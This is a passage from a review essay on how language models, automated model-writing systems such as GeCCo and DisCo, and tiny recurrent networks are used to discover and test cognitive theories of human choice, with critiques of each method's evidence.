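Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In each, people chose the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting the good ratings and following the best expert. The new model scored 71.7, level with Centaur. They conclude that people combine these two shortcuts rather than weighing up all the ratings.

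That conclusion does not follow from the equations. Counting gives every expert a weight of 1. In their model, following the best expert means weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that each expert outvotes all the lesser ones together. An average of two sets of weights is just another set of weights. The final model therefore is a weighing of all the ratings, with different weights from those in the original study. If following the best expert counts for 80% of the average (a figure chosen for illustration), the weights compare as follows, with the best expert's set to 1:

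| | 90% expert | 80% expert | 70% expert | 60% expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing in the original study | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Average of the two shortcuts | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ideal weights, if experts err independently | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The last row comes from rational analysis. The best way to combine independent experts' judgments is to weight each expert by the logarithm of the odds that they are right, which is ln(0.9/0.1) for the first expert. This published result has the same problem as the Ana and Ben example, because someone who mixed two shortcuts would choose much like someone who weighed the evidence almost ideally.

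A researcher could find out which process people use by hiding the ratings and having participants uncover them one at a time. People who follow the best expert should often stop at the first rating on which the products differ, while people who count should uncover all eight.

The evidence is also thin. The dataset had fewer than 100 participants, and Binz and colleagues used only those held out for testing, which by their usual split would be about ten people. They revised the model after looking at these people's choices, then scored it on the same choices. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, they did not run a new experiment. The study was also part of Psych-101, so Centaur had already trained on data from other people doing the same task. More generally, Oh and Gobet warn that nobody has validated such models as guides to what is predictable in unfamiliar experiments, where psychologists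 would most like to use them.

### Language models that write the theory

In the Centaur study, the researchers themselves translated DeepSeek-R1's explanation into equations. Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) automated that step with a system called GeCCo. A language model receives a description of the task and some participants' data, and writes a cognitive model as a short computer program. The system fits the program to data, tells the language model how well the program predicted, and prompts it for a better one. *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) reports that GeCCo worked in decision-making, learning, planning and working memory, and that its programs often matched or beat established models. Some differed from any existing model.

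Researchers can read a program line by line, so its proposed mechanism is explicit. But Wulff and Mata warn that easy formalisation could produce many models that look rigorous but have little theory behind them. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and only three of the five final programs for each task were valid. Some of the invalid programs used the participant's actual response to predict that response. Others had scoring mistakes, such as probabilities that did not add up to 1.

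Kwon and colleagues built a rival system, DisCo, that rejects programs of this kind and prunes redundant parameters. When they switched off both safeguards on a planning task, the average score improved from 221 to 158 (lower is better) but varied widely between runs. They suspect that scores improved partly because some programs broke the rules. A psychologist who judged these programs only by fit would have preferred the ones produced without the safeguards, despite their flaws.

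DisCo also produced a program whose mechanism differs from the standard model's. In one task people choose between three options, and the best one changes every 15 trials. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's program uses a single learning rate, but the value of an option fades while the person isn't choosing it. If an option starts at 0.5 and loses a tenth of its value on each trial, it is worth about 0.30 after 5 trials and 0.10 after 15, whereas in the standard model it would stay at 0.5. DisCo's program therefore predicts that the longer people have left an option alone, the slower they will be to return to it once it has become the best one.

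An experiment could test for forgetting by varying how long each option goes unchosen before it becomes the best. That would be much stronger evidence for forgetting than DisCo's better fit. Kwon and colleagues offer weaker support for their planning models. In these models, a parameter for thinking ahead was lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQs, but the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2 in size, and many other planning models might show them too.

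### Reasoning written by a model

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to get an explanation in words along with each prediction. They started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and gave it gambles from choices13k. For each problem, the model wrote 12 answers, each with some reasoning followed by a prediction of how many people would choose each option. The reward for a prediction was

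1 − |predicted share − actual share|

If 71% of people chose an option and the model predicted 60%, it received a reward of 0.89. Training then made answers with higher rewards more likely. Training did not specify what the model should write in its reasoning, but it gave a small bonus for putting the reasoning before the prediction.

On new problems, the model's predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points, the same as those of Qwen models fine-tuned to predict without reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4.1 sort the model's reasoning by the psychological ideas in it. Calculating expected values and avoiding risk came up most, each in roughly a third of the passages, followed by ideas such as loss aversion.

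In one control, the researchers replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary person who always picks the option with the higher expected value. The reasoning soon focused on expected values, so it responds to the data. Risk aversion still came up occasionally, possibly because the prompt described the task as being about human choices.

The researchers take the prominence of expected values as a reason to pay more attention to rational accounts of choice, but another of their controls makes this less convincing. A smaller model, Gemma 2B, failed to calculate expected values in its reasoning and predicted badly when trained this way. When they fine-tuned it to predict without reasoning, it did about as well as Qwen. Good predictions evidently don't require a written calculation, so finding one in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that people perform it.

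The text is also written from the wrong point of view. The researchers compare the training to learning to reason like a psychologist, and the model writes about the biases people are likely to have. Someone deciding whether to gamble does not usually think about how risk-averse people tend to be. The ideas probably come from psychology in the model's pretraining data, and the researchers doubt that this training would have led a model to prospect theory if its pretraining text had predated the theory.

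People's own explanations of their choices are closer to the process, though people can be wrong about their reasons. Wulff and Mata describe a study in which researchers turned dozens of possible reasons for a choice into formal rules, then used a language model to match participants' explanations to those rules. The rules accounted for people's choices better than prospect theory did. A researcher could ask participants to think aloud and check whether those who mention expected values choose differently when the multiplication gets harder.

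### Networks small enough to read

Another way to get from prediction to mechanism is to use a predictive model small enough for a person to see everything it does. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted recurrent networks with one to four units to the choices of individual people and animals in reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than the usual cognitive models. A recurrent network carries its memory from one trial to the next in its units, so the whole memory of a one-unit network is a single number.

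Researchers can therefore draw the network's strategy as a graph, with the number's current value, V, on one axis and its change after a reward on the other. For the simple learning rule that Namazova and colleagues used, the change is 0.5 × (1 − V), so the graph is a straight line that falls from 0.5 at V = 0 to zero at V = 1. If the line for a network fitted to one person bends, that person's learning rate seems to depend on what they already expect, which the simple rule can't express. Researchers can compare any two models this way, including ones that nobody wrote as equations.

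Kwon and colleagues object that such methods depend on constraints that researchers choose in advance, which limits the mechanisms they can discover. For example, a network with one unit can't represent a strategy that needs two separate memories. The graph also describes a pattern of behaviour, which a brain might produce with many more variables. A good test would be to find the sequences of rewards after which the network and the simple rule disagree most, and give them to new participants. If people's choices matched the network's predictions on those sequences too, its strategy would be more than a convenient summary of the original data.

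### Looking inside the large models

Researchers could also study the internal activity of Centaur or Arithmetic-GPT. Zhu and colleagues began this work by finding curves in Arithmetic-GPT's embeddings, and they leave the search for new mechanisms inside the model to future work. Binz and colleagues want to study Centaur with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that researchers can try to name, and then test the resulting ideas on people.

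Both steps are necessary. Suppose researchers found a feature in Centaur that becomes active when a gamble's worst outcome is zero. They would first have to suppress it and see whether Centaur's predictions change, because a network can represent something without using it. If the predictions did change, that would show that Centaur uses the feature to predict people's choices, but people might still choose in another way.

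The researchers could then offer people a gamble with the same expected value but a higher worst payoff, such as an 80% chance of 3.75 points and a 20% chance of 1 point. If more people gambled, it might be because the worst payoff matters to them, but prospect theory predicts the same shift. Recording where people look would help separate the two explanations, since someone who decides by the worst payoff has little reason to look at the 3.75.
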